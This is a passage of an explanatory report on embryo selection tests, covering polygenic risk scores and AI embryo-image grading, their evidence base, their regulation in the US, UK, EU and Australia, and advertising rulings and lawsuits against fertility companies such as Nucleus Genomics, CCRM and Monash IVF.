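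Defenders are right that sibling comparisons test the central claim, that a score predicts which of two siblings is at higher risk. The evidence is good for type 2 diabetes. But these studies used DNA from adults, so they don't test how well a company reads DNA from a few embryo cells. They also can't show whether couples who receive scores go through more IVF cycles, have fewer babies or misunderstand their reports.

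Researchers could answer those questions within two or three years by giving some couples their scores, withholding them from others, and comparing births, cycles, anxiety and understanding. A reasonable standard would be sibling validation for each disease, a short trial of this kind, and long-term follow-up of the children. Sellers have met part of the first requirement. Requiring lifelong outcomes before anyone may use a score would rule out even a good score.

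The HFEA's scientific advisers warn that screening will probably lower a couple's chance of having a baby because the couple will exclude healthy embryos. The chance would fall if couples discarded embryos with high scores, but not if they used the scores only to choose the order of transfer and were willing to use every embryo.

### May couples use imperfect information?

The founder of Avenues, a British fertility clinic, argues in BioNews' *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK* that uncertainty is no reason to ban polygenic embryo tests. Only about a third of IVF cycles lead to a birth, and doctors use probabilistic calculators for cancer and heart disease every day. The founder would allow the tests only for health and make counselling compulsory.

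The comparison with heart calculators is only partly convincing. Doctors use them to decide on treatments that trials have tested, and can update the estimate as a patient ages, but a couple can't change their choice of embryo after the birth. Still, even a weak score can help a couple decide between embryos that are otherwise equal.

ASRM accepts that doctors should respect patients' choices but says autonomy alone does not justify widespread use of an unsettled technology. It wants counsellors to explain that the benefit is unproven, that a cycle may yield only one usable embryo, and that treatments may improve before a disease appears. It also wants them to warn parents that the results may reveal risks in their own families. This advice would improve consultations today, although ASRM offers it for a time when clinics may provide the test.

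However, counselling can't make up for missing data. If a score hasn't been tested in Nigerian siblings, a counsellor can explain this to a Nigerian couple but can't tell them how well it ranks their embryos.

### Objections that better scores would not answer

Some opponents would restrict the practice however accurate it became. Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025) argue this in *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. "Even if embryo screening were flawless, it would still be wrong," they write. They object to destroying embryos or freezing them indefinitely, and to ranking future children like products. They also fear that children will feel bound by the expectations of parents who paid for the selection.

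BioNews' *Event Review* also opposes embryo selection, whether for traits or disease. It rejects "procreative beneficence", the philosopher Julian Savulescu's idea that parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life.

The objection to destroying embryos also applies to chromosome testing and ordinary grading, and so to much of modern IVF. The objection to ranking children doesn't depend on an embryo's moral status, and it becomes stronger as the scores improve, because parents would have more control over which child they have. Better evidence would therefore divide today's opponents, since ASRM might come to accept screening for disease while Waters and colleagues would have more reason to oppose it.

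Waters and colleagues also argue that the tests' benefits are weak. They cite a 2024 review which estimated that between 10 and 5,000 IVF patients must be tested to prevent one case. Preventing one case per 5,000 patients is a negligible benefit, but preventing one per ten would be substantial if the disease were serious. An argument based on accuracy would therefore support different rules for different diseases and families, whereas their moral argument supports restricting all of these tests.

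### Who checks the accuracy claim?

A regulator can license a clinic or forbid a test without checking whether the test's predictions are accurate. In December 2026, patients can expect the following checks before they see a score:

| | AI image score | Polygenic score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The FDA reviews it for a specific use | No federal check of the prediction; New York reviews many tests |
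| United Kingdom | Medical device rules apply, but the HFEA doesn't approve the software | Clinics may not use it, and no British body checks scores bought abroad |
| European Union | An outside assessor usually reviews it | An assessor usually reviews commercial tests; national law may forbid their use |

### The United States

American law treats software that analyses embryo images as a class II medical device, the middle of three risk classes. The rule, in eCFR's *Assisted Reproduction Devices*, dates from 2015. It requires clinical testing, evidence that the algorithm gives reproducible results, and measurements of predictive accuracy "at the subject and embryo levels", meaning for patients as well as individual embryos. It doesn't specifically require a test of how well the software ranks each patient's embryos.

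The maker of embryo-image software must include a detailed summary of its clinical tests in the labelling, which goes to the clinic. The same part of the eCFR doesn't require written information for patients, so a patient may never see the evidence that the FDA reviewed. It does require such information, including the main results, for a device that holds embryos in the patient's vagina instead of an incubator.

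The FDA cleared Alife's Embryo Predict as "substantially equivalent" to Eeva, an older system that predicted which embryos would become blastocysts. Embryo Predict scores embryos that are already blastocysts, so the comparison alone is little evidence of its accuracy. The FDA also reviewed Alife's two clinical studies. The FDA says the score is "not a direct prediction of clinical pregnancy". In Alife's calibration analysis, pregnancy rates generally rose with the score. This supports using the score to rank embryos, but it doesn't show that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of pregnancy.

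The FDA cleared the software only as an aid to embryologists, and the trial gives no reason to treat its score as final. About 76% of the 25 patients whose embryologist overruled the software became pregnant, compared with 72% of the other 108. This difference could easily be due to chance.

A product can also be cleared for a narrower purpose than a patient assumes. The FDA cleared Fairtility's CHLOE BLAST in August 2025, according to Innolitics' *CHLOE BLAST* (2025), a page in a database of device clearances. The clearance covers predicting whether an embryo will reach the blastocyst stage, as an aid to choosing embryos on day 3, but not predicting which blastocyst will lead to a baby. A clinic that advertises "FDA-cleared AI" should say which prediction the FDA reviewed.

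Polygenic scores have largely not undergone this kind of review. The FDA traditionally left most laboratory-developed tests (tests that a single laboratory designs and performs) alone. In 2024 it issued a rule that would have gradually applied medical device law to them. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, holding that the FDA lacked authority to regulate these laboratory services as devices. The FDA withdrew the rule that September.

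Laboratories that test patients still need federal certification under a law called CLIA, which covers the quality of laboratory work, such as whether a test measures DNA reliably. CLIA doesn't require proof that a score built from that DNA predicts diabetes. New York also requires a state permit for any laboratory that tests samples from New York, and the state generally reviews the validity of laboratory-developed tests before patients can use them. But some companies calculate scores from another laboratory's data, and a permit to read the DNA doesn't by itself validate those calculations.

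### The United Kingdom and the American detour

British law lists the purposes for which a clinic may test an embryo, and testing for any other purpose is illegal. Thompson, who runs the HFEA, sets out its position in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*. A clinic may test for a serious condition only where there is a particular risk of it, usually because the family carries a known genetic fault. The HFEA's board confirmed in September 2025 that polygenic screening fits none of the permitted purposes. Merron, a health minister, also called it unlawful in a written answer to Parliament that December (*Genetics*, 2025). A clinic that offered it could lose its licence and face criminal charges, according to the NHS's Genomics Education Programme.

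BioNews' *PGT-P in the UK* objects that weak evidence doesn't make a test illegal. It notes that the HFEA's advisers rated PGT-A red in 2019, citing a lack of benefit and some evidence of harm, but by 2023 rated it green for reducing miscarriage. (PGT-A is still rated red for another use, according to BioNews' *Remarks from the fertility regulator*.) Evidence can change, but that doesn't answer the HFEA's legal argument. The law already permits testing for chromosome abnormalities, while polygenic screening would need a new permitted purpose, which only Parliament can add.

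BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* reports that some patients get around the ban by obtaining the genetic data from a permitted embryo test, sending it to an American company for scoring, and then asking their British clinic to transfer a particular embryo. Two patients at Avenues did this in 2025.

It is disputed whether a laboratory must give patients the data on their embryos. Thompson argues that embryo data which clinics can't lawfully use in treatment are not the patient's personal data, so the patient has no automatic right to them. The founder of Avenues believes that refusing to hand them over would have been illegal. According to BioNews, neither the courts nor the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data law, has given a definitive answer. Thompson's argument seems weak, because data can relate to a person whether or not a clinic may act on them,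 and an embryo's genome reveals part of each parent's genome. A court could still decide that the data belong to a separate entity.

A patient who gets her scores may still be unable to use them, because HFEA licence condition T88 forbids clinics to transfer an embryo after a genetic test that the HFEA has not authorised. If scoring existing data counts as a test, a literal reading could bar the transfer of every embryo the American company scored, including the one the embryologist would have chosen anyway. Thompson describes a narrower prohibition, under which a clinician acts unlawfully by following a patient's preference if it is based on polygenic results.

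That rule is hard to enforce. As BioNews points out, British clinics routinely ask patients which embryo they want thawed, and patients don't have to give a reason. A patient who says nothing about her American report may get the embryo she wants. If she asks her doctor to help her understand it, she reveals a preference that the clinic can't lawfully follow. The rule therefore discourages her from discussing the score with the person best placed to correct a misunderstanding.

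Image software is legal in Great Britain if it meets medical device rules, and products with a European CE mark are accepted there. The HFEA rates some optional treatments by colour, which can help patients judge the published evidence, but it doesn't test each company's algorithm before clinics use it.

### The European Union and Australia

In the EU, embryo-image software needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. A notified body, usually a private company authorised by a government, normally reviews the clinical evidence. Embryo Predict received its mark in October 2025 (Gullapalli, 2025, *Alife Health's AI embryo selection tool gains CE mark*), seven months before its American clearance. European patients may find it harder to see the evidence, because the regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk devices. Some older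 products can stay on sale under earlier, looser rules until the end of 2028.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Makers will have to manage the quality of their training data, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. These duties don't yet apply. The Act originally set their start date as 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. The effect of the accuracy requirement will depend largely on which measure makers are allowed to state, since iDAScore's developers had both 0.95 and 0.67 to choose from.

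A separate EU regulation covers genetic tests. Commercial tests normally need a notified body's review, while hospitals can use tests they develop themselves under lighter rules. Each country decides which embryo tests its clinics may perform. Germany permits testing only when there is a high risk of a serious hereditary disease, or to detect severe damage likely to cause a miscarriage or stillbirth. An ordinary couple could not test embryos there to lower their child's risk of type 2 diabetes. An ethics committee must approve each case.

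Australia also limits the purposes of embryo testing, and its rules exclude traits such as intelligence. Yet Pillay, in *ART in Focus*, reports that new genetic testing methods at Monash IVF, a large Australian provider, raised ethical and legal concerns. Monash had used a new method to look for chromosome errors, which the rules allow, so the limits on purpose did not protect its patients from inaccurate results.

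## How have exaggerated claims been challenged?

No American federal agency checks a polygenic score before a company sells it, so challenges to a company's claims come afterwards. Scientists and competitors criticised Nucleus Genomics' marketing for more than a year before an advertising industry body ruled on it in September 2026. Patients who bought PGT-A have sued instead, with little success so far in the United States, though one suit in Australia ended in a large settlement.

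### From launch to subway posters

Nucleus Genomics launched its embryo product on 4 June 2025, in partnership with Genomic Prediction. In its press release, Nucleus described health as reaching "our full potential" and proposed to apply that idea "to life's inception". Scientific American objected to the company's phrase "genetic optimization", because the company only helps parents choose among the embryos they have and doesn't improve any of them. It also criticised Nucleus for making genetic counselling optional.

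Herasight entered the market soon afterwards and, according to Astral Codex Ten, accused Nucleus of misleading and unreliable predictions. Herasight sells a competing IQ score, so it had a commercial reason to criticize Nucleus, but it also had the expertise to spot weak evidence.

In October, Nucleus claimed in *Genomics Goes Public* (2025) that choosing among five embryos could reduce disease risk by more than 50%. The liability model can produce such a figure if every embryo would lead to a birth. In the earlier example of a common disease, allowing for failed transfers cut the relative reduction from 55% to 34%.

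The company then advertised across New York in November. TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics subway ad blitz triggers fraud allegations and a competitor lawsuit* (2025) reports more than 1,000 advertisements in subway cars and another 1,000 on the streets. They carried the slogans "Have your best baby" and "IVF done right", and the claims "IQ is 50% genetic" and "Height is 80% genetic". Nucleus couldn't offer its service in New York at the time. The city's transit authority did reject some advertisements on policy grounds, not because they were inaccurate. These read "Have a girl" and "Have a boy", and a genetic test can easily identify an embryo's sex.

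*Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) describes the campaign as advertising for elective IVF, meaning IVF for people who don't medically need it. An exaggerated claim can harm these people more than patients already in treatment, because it may persuade them to accept the cost and medical risks of IVF just to have their embryos scored.

Critics also alleged that Nucleus had used AI-generated customer testimonials and plagiarised white papers. According to TBPN Digest, the founder, Kian Sadeghi, responded with accusations about competitors and did not rebut the substance of the allegations. In a Sky News story carried by Coast FM, Sadeghi defended the word "best", saying it meant using science to reduce disease risk and, for interested parents, to predict height. The behavioural geneticist Eric Turkheimer called Nucleus and Orchid "new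 eugenics companies", a moral objection that advertising reviewers don't settle.

### What "IQ is 50% genetic" leaves out

The statement about IQ fairly summarizes real research. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for. Karavani and colleagues assumed a heritability of 60–80% for IQ in their 2019 study, so the posters' figure was, if anything, low.

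Heritability describes differences across a population, not an individual child. Even if the heritability of IQ is 50%, a child with an IQ of 110 doesn't owe 55 of those points to her genes. Heritability can also change without any change in people's DNA. If a country gave all its children equally good schools, schooling would account for less of the remaining variation in IQ, and heritability would rise.

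The posters advertised a test, but a heritability of 50% shows only how well a perfect genetic test could predict a trait. Real scores detect just part of the genetic influence, and embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do. The table uses the formulas from earlier sections and assumes that each score keeps its full accuracy among siblings.

| Score for IQ | Variance explained | Expected gain with five embryos | Sibling pairs in the right order |
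|---|---|---|---|
| Useless score | 0% | 0 points | 50% |
| Score available in 2019 | 4% | 2.5 points | 56% |
| Herasight's score | 16% | 4.9 points | 62% |
| Perfect score, if heritability is 50% | 50% | 8.7 points | 74% |

"IQ is 50% genetic" is equally true in all four rows, so a company whose test was no better than chance could have put up the same posters. But a commuter who sees the sentence next to "Have your best baby" will probably think it describes what the company can do, perhaps that it can control half of a child's intelligence.

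A poster about the test itself might have read, "Given two siblings, our test picks the one with the higher IQ 62 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance." Nucleus would have had to replace the 62 with its own figure. The height statement leaves a similar gap, since the height score that Karavani and colleagues used explained 24% of the variance, well below 80%.

### The advertising ruling

On 11 September 2026, the National Advertising Division (NAD) recommended that Nucleus Genomics modify its advertising. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the marketing of Nucleus IVF+, the company's IVF package, overstated accuracy for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. According to an article that Simplify reprints, the advertising conveyed that the company could reliably pick out the embryo with the highest future IQ. Nucleus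 said it would appeal.

The word "conveyed" is important because NAD reviews what an advertisement implies as well as what it states. It can therefore object to an advertisement even if every sentence in it is true. The message about IQ was also easy to test. If a score explains 16% of the variance, the top-scored of five embryos would have the highest IQ only about 35% of the time.

Eye colour is a more surprising item on the list, because a few genes account for most of the difference between blue and brown eyes, so DNA predicts eye colour far better than IQ. But green and hazel eyes are harder to predict, and a company can exaggerate the accuracy of even a good test.

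The National Advertising Division (NAD) is part of BBB National Programs, which runs the American advertising industry's system of self-regulation. A competitor can bring a case, or NAD can open one based on its own monitoring. The advertiser submits its evidence, and NAD decides whether it supports the claims. NAD is not a government agency and can't fine a company, order refunds or force it to take down a poster.

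An advertiser that disagrees with an NAD decision can appeal to a panel of the National Advertising Review Board. The supplement maker Niagen appealed a March 2026 decision, and on 21 May the panel recommended that the company change or drop several health claims (BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Recommends Niagen Modify or Discontinue Certain Tru Niagen* (2026)). No decision on Nucleus's appeal appears to have been published by early December.

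If an advertiser refuses to comply, the National Advertising Division (NAD) can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, which decides whether to act. NAD referred Ava Science, which sold an ovulation-tracking bracelet, after the company declined to confirm that it would change its claims (BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Refers Advertising Claims Made by Ava Science* (2020)). In August 2025, it referred Next Health, a longevity clinic that had not stated that it would comply (BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Refers Next Health Executive Physical Health-Related Claims* (2025)).

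Many advertisers cooperate with the National Advertising Division (NAD), since a referral to federal regulators is bad publicity and may lead to an investigation. Viome, which sells a home test for mouth and throat cancer, had advertised "substantially higher accuracy" than existing screening. BBB National Programs reported that Viome modified that claim during NAD's review and agreed to comply with the rest of the decision.

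Nucleus kept making large claims after the recommendation. By 27 September it was promoting a gap of 14 IQ points, apparently between a couple's best and worst embryos. In December, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* was still quoting the company's slogan, "have your best baby". Such vague praise, which American lawyers call puffery, is hard to challenge because it contains no figure that a reviewer could compare with the evidence.

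### PGT-A reaches the American courts

PGT-A is far more common than polygenic screening, and its results sound more definite. Patients sued Natera, a large American testing company, in 2024, and a complaint against Genomic Prediction followed in March 2026. The fullest ruling so far came in a case against CCRM, a chain of fertility clinics.

Three women who had bought PGT-A filed a proposed class action against CCRM in Colorado in May 2025. They alleged that CCRM had made false or misleading claims, including that the test raised live birth rates, cut the risk of miscarriage to below 5% and was 95–98% accurate. They said they would not have bought the test without those claims.

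The accuracy claim raises the same problem as the poster about IQ. A laboratory might correctly count the chromosomes in a few biopsied cells 97% of the time. A patient who reads "97% accurate" may well assume that 97% of "normal" embryos become babies and that testing improves their chance of having one, but neither follows from the laboratory's accuracy.

CCRM replied that the women's suit "fundamentally mischaracterize[s] the purpose and limits" of PGT-A, according to Mealey's *Clinics Move To Dismiss Case Saying Its Embryo Tests Were Faulty, Misleading* (2025). CCRM also argued that the claims were filed too late, too vague and unsupported by an expert, according to Law360's *Tyman et al v. CCRM Parent Holdings, Inc et al*.

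Judge S. Kato Crews dismissed the case on 17 June 2026 without deciding any of this. American federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiffs have standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own. In his order, *Stacy Tyman, et al. v. CCRM Parent Holdings, Inc., et al* (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026), he noted that none of the women alleged that her own test was inaccurate, that she had failed to become pregnant or that she had miscarried. They cited studies that cast doubt on CCRM's claims, but the only loss they alleged was having paid for the test.

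Crews relied partly on a very similar Delaware case against Ovation Fertility, a network of laboratories. A judge had dismissed that case in September 2025 for the same reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ovation Fertility Defeats Deceptive Genetic Test Marketing Suit* (2025). A month earlier, a California judge had dismissed a suit against another embryo-testing company because the two plaintiffs had not set out their claims in enough detail (Mealey's *False Advertising Suit Against IVF Embryo-Testing Company Dismissed* (2025)).

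None of the three rulings established that the advertising was true. The Colorado and Delaware cases were dismissed without prejudice, so the plaintiffs can file again. A company that cited these cases as proof that PGT-A works would be exaggerating what the courts decided.

The Colorado plaintiffs asked Crews in July to reconsider. They argued that the way the test works made the burden he had set "scientifically and practically impossible to satisfy" (Mealey's, *Women Ask Judge To Reconsider Order Dismissing Suit Alleging Faulty Embryo Tests*, 2026).

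In May 2026 an Illinois judge ruled that an insurer did not have to cover Reproductive Genetics Institute in a class action over its advertising of an IVF test, according to Bloomberg Law's *Berkshire Insurer Wins Bid Over IVF Testing Class Suit Coverage* (2026). If other policies have similar terms, companies may have to pay for their own defence even when a suit fails, which gives them a reason to advertise more carefully.

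### The Monash IVF settlement

In the Australian case, patients said a test had caused them to lose embryos. Monash IVF and related companies offered the test, a non-invasive version of PGT-A, between May 2019 and October 2020. It analysed DNA that embryos had shed into the fluid around them, so embryologists didn't need to take a biopsy. The companies tested up to 13,000 embryos this way, according to AAP's *Monash IVF settles class action for 56 million*.

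Former patients alleged that the test had a false-positive rate of 35% and that Monash IVF had not told them about this risk. They also alleged that employees had doctored the results of a clinical trial and forged patients' signatures on consent forms. University of New England's *Monash IVF $56 million settlement explored by Prof. Sonia Allan* (2024) reports that more than 700 people joined the class action.

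On 20 August 2024, the two sides agreed to settle. Monash would pay A$40 million to the patients and A$16 million in legal costs, according to a notice from the Supreme Court of Victoria (2024), which had to approve the agreement. If 700 patients shared the A$40 million equally, each would receive about A$57,000. Monash said the settlement was not an admission of liability and that it had defended the claim (PET's *Monash IVF agrees payout over embryo testing method*). Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

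According to the Supreme Court of Victoria (2023), those who could claim included patients whose embryos the companies had classified as abnormal and then destroyed, discarded or not transferred. The American plaintiffs complained about what they had paid, whereas these patients could point to particular embryos they had lost the chance to use.

Even so, none of them could easily have proved that a particular embryo would have become a child. Suppose a patient discarded three embryos after abnormal results, and 35% of such results were wrong. If the errors were independent, there would be a 73% chance that at least one embryo was normal. But if a normal embryo had a 50% chance of leading to a birth, the chance that she lost at least one baby would be only 44%. A court that asked whether each loss was more likely than not would accept that she had lost a normal embryo, but not that she had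 lost a child.

The answer also depends on what "false-positive rate" means. If the test wrongly flagged 35% of normal embryos as abnormal, half of all embryos were normal, and the test caught every abnormal one, then only 26% of abnormal results were wrong. The patient's chance of having lost a normal embryo would fall to 59%. Under either definition, many patients in a group of several hundred almost certainly lost normal embryos, although nobody could say which ones. A settlement can compensate the whole group without identifying them.

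### Why a wrong probability is hard to prove wrong

Suppose a clinic advertises a miscarriage rate of 5% after PGT-A, and the true rate is 10%. A patient who miscarries can describe her loss to a judge, but it is weak evidence against the clinic, because 5 in 100 patients would miscarry even if the advertisement were correct. A patient who saw the same advertisement and had a healthy baby was misled just as much.

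The clinic's records could settle whether the advertised miscarriage rate is accurate. Among 1,000 pregnancies, there would be about 50 miscarriages at the advertised rate and about 100 at the true rate, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. The best evidence against a false probability is therefore a count of outcomes across many patients, but a federal court first asks what happened to the few who are suing.

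Crews's rule sensibly stops people from suing over a product that gave them everything they wanted. A buyer can still claim that she received less than she paid for, a theory lawyers call "benefit of the bargain". Crews considered this theory but followed courts that require facts showing the plaintiff's own purchase was worth less than she had been led to expect.

That requirement suits a product that either works or fails, such as a contaminated bottle of baby powder, better than one that offers a chance. A lottery that advertises a 1-in-10 chance of winning but sells tickets with a 1-in-100 chance overcharges every buyer, including the winners. If PGT-A raises a patient's chance of a birth by less than the clinic advertised, she too has received less than she paid for, whatever happens to her pregnancy. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the advertising was false, and they might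 lose, but this seems a better reason to test the evidence at trial than to require each of them to have had a miscarriage.

Polygenic scores are even harder to challenge in this way. Suppose a report gives the chosen embryo a 9% risk of type 2 diabetes, and the child develops the disease at 50. This doesn't show that the report was wrong, because 9 in 100 such children would develop the disease even if the report were perfect. Nor can the child be compared with the siblings who might have been healthier, because they were never born. Time is also a problem. CCRM has already argued that legal claims about PGT-A came too late, even though PGT-A's results appear within months. A company that scores an embryo in 2026 may no longer exist when the child is old enough to develop heart disease.

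*Nucleus and Orchid Embryo Testing Investigation* is a notice from a plaintiffs' law firm that is investigating whether the two companies overstated the reliability of their scores. Law firms often publish such notices to find clients, and this one does not mean that anyone has sued.

### Who can challenge what

| Route | What the challenger must show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Private suit in a US federal court | The named plaintiffs suffered an injury of their own | Compensation |
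| FTC | The claim is likely to mislead buyers or lacks adequate evidence | A binding order, sometimes refunds |
| NAD | The advertisement conveys a message that the advertiser's evidence doesn't support | A recommendation, with possible referral to the FTC |

The Federal Trade Commission and the National Advertising Division judge whether the evidence supports an advertising claim, so they can challenge it without proving that it harmed a particular patient or waiting until the children reach middle age. A company that claims it can pick the embryo with the highest IQ has to produce evidence that it can.

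In 2014 the FTC took action against GeneLink and a former subsidiary, which sold supplements and skin products supposedly tailored to customers' DNA. The FTC said the companies had no reliable evidence for claims that the products could treat diabetes and heart disease. The case was the FTC's first against marketers of genomics products, according to Truth in Advertising's *Best Reader Tips of 2021*. But the FTC covers the whole economy and can pursue only a small share of misleading advertisements.

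Advertising review is faster, but it doesn't compensate anyone and can come too late. Ten months passed between the subway campaign and the NAD recommendation. By then news sites and social media had spread the slogans well beyond New York. In November 2026, the British charity PET held an event on the wider problem that advertising, apps and influencers make it hard to tell fertility facts from misinformation (Starr, 2026, *Under the Influence*).

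None of these cases concerned AI image grading, and no court or advertising body appears to have published a ruling on it. A patient would find such a case very hard to win. In the iDAScore trial, the software and the embryologist disagreed for about 34% of patients. If the embryologist's choice would have led to a pregnancy in 45% of those disagreements, then about 15 in 100 patients whose software-chosen embryo failed would have become pregnant with the embryologist's choice. Nobody can tell which 15, and some patients who became pregnant with the software's choice would not have done so with the embryologist's.

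An advertising reviewer could assess the claim without identifying those patients. The reviewer could compare the "similar" pregnancy and birth rates in Vitrolife's brochure with the trial's published interval, and ask whether the brochure would mislead clinics.
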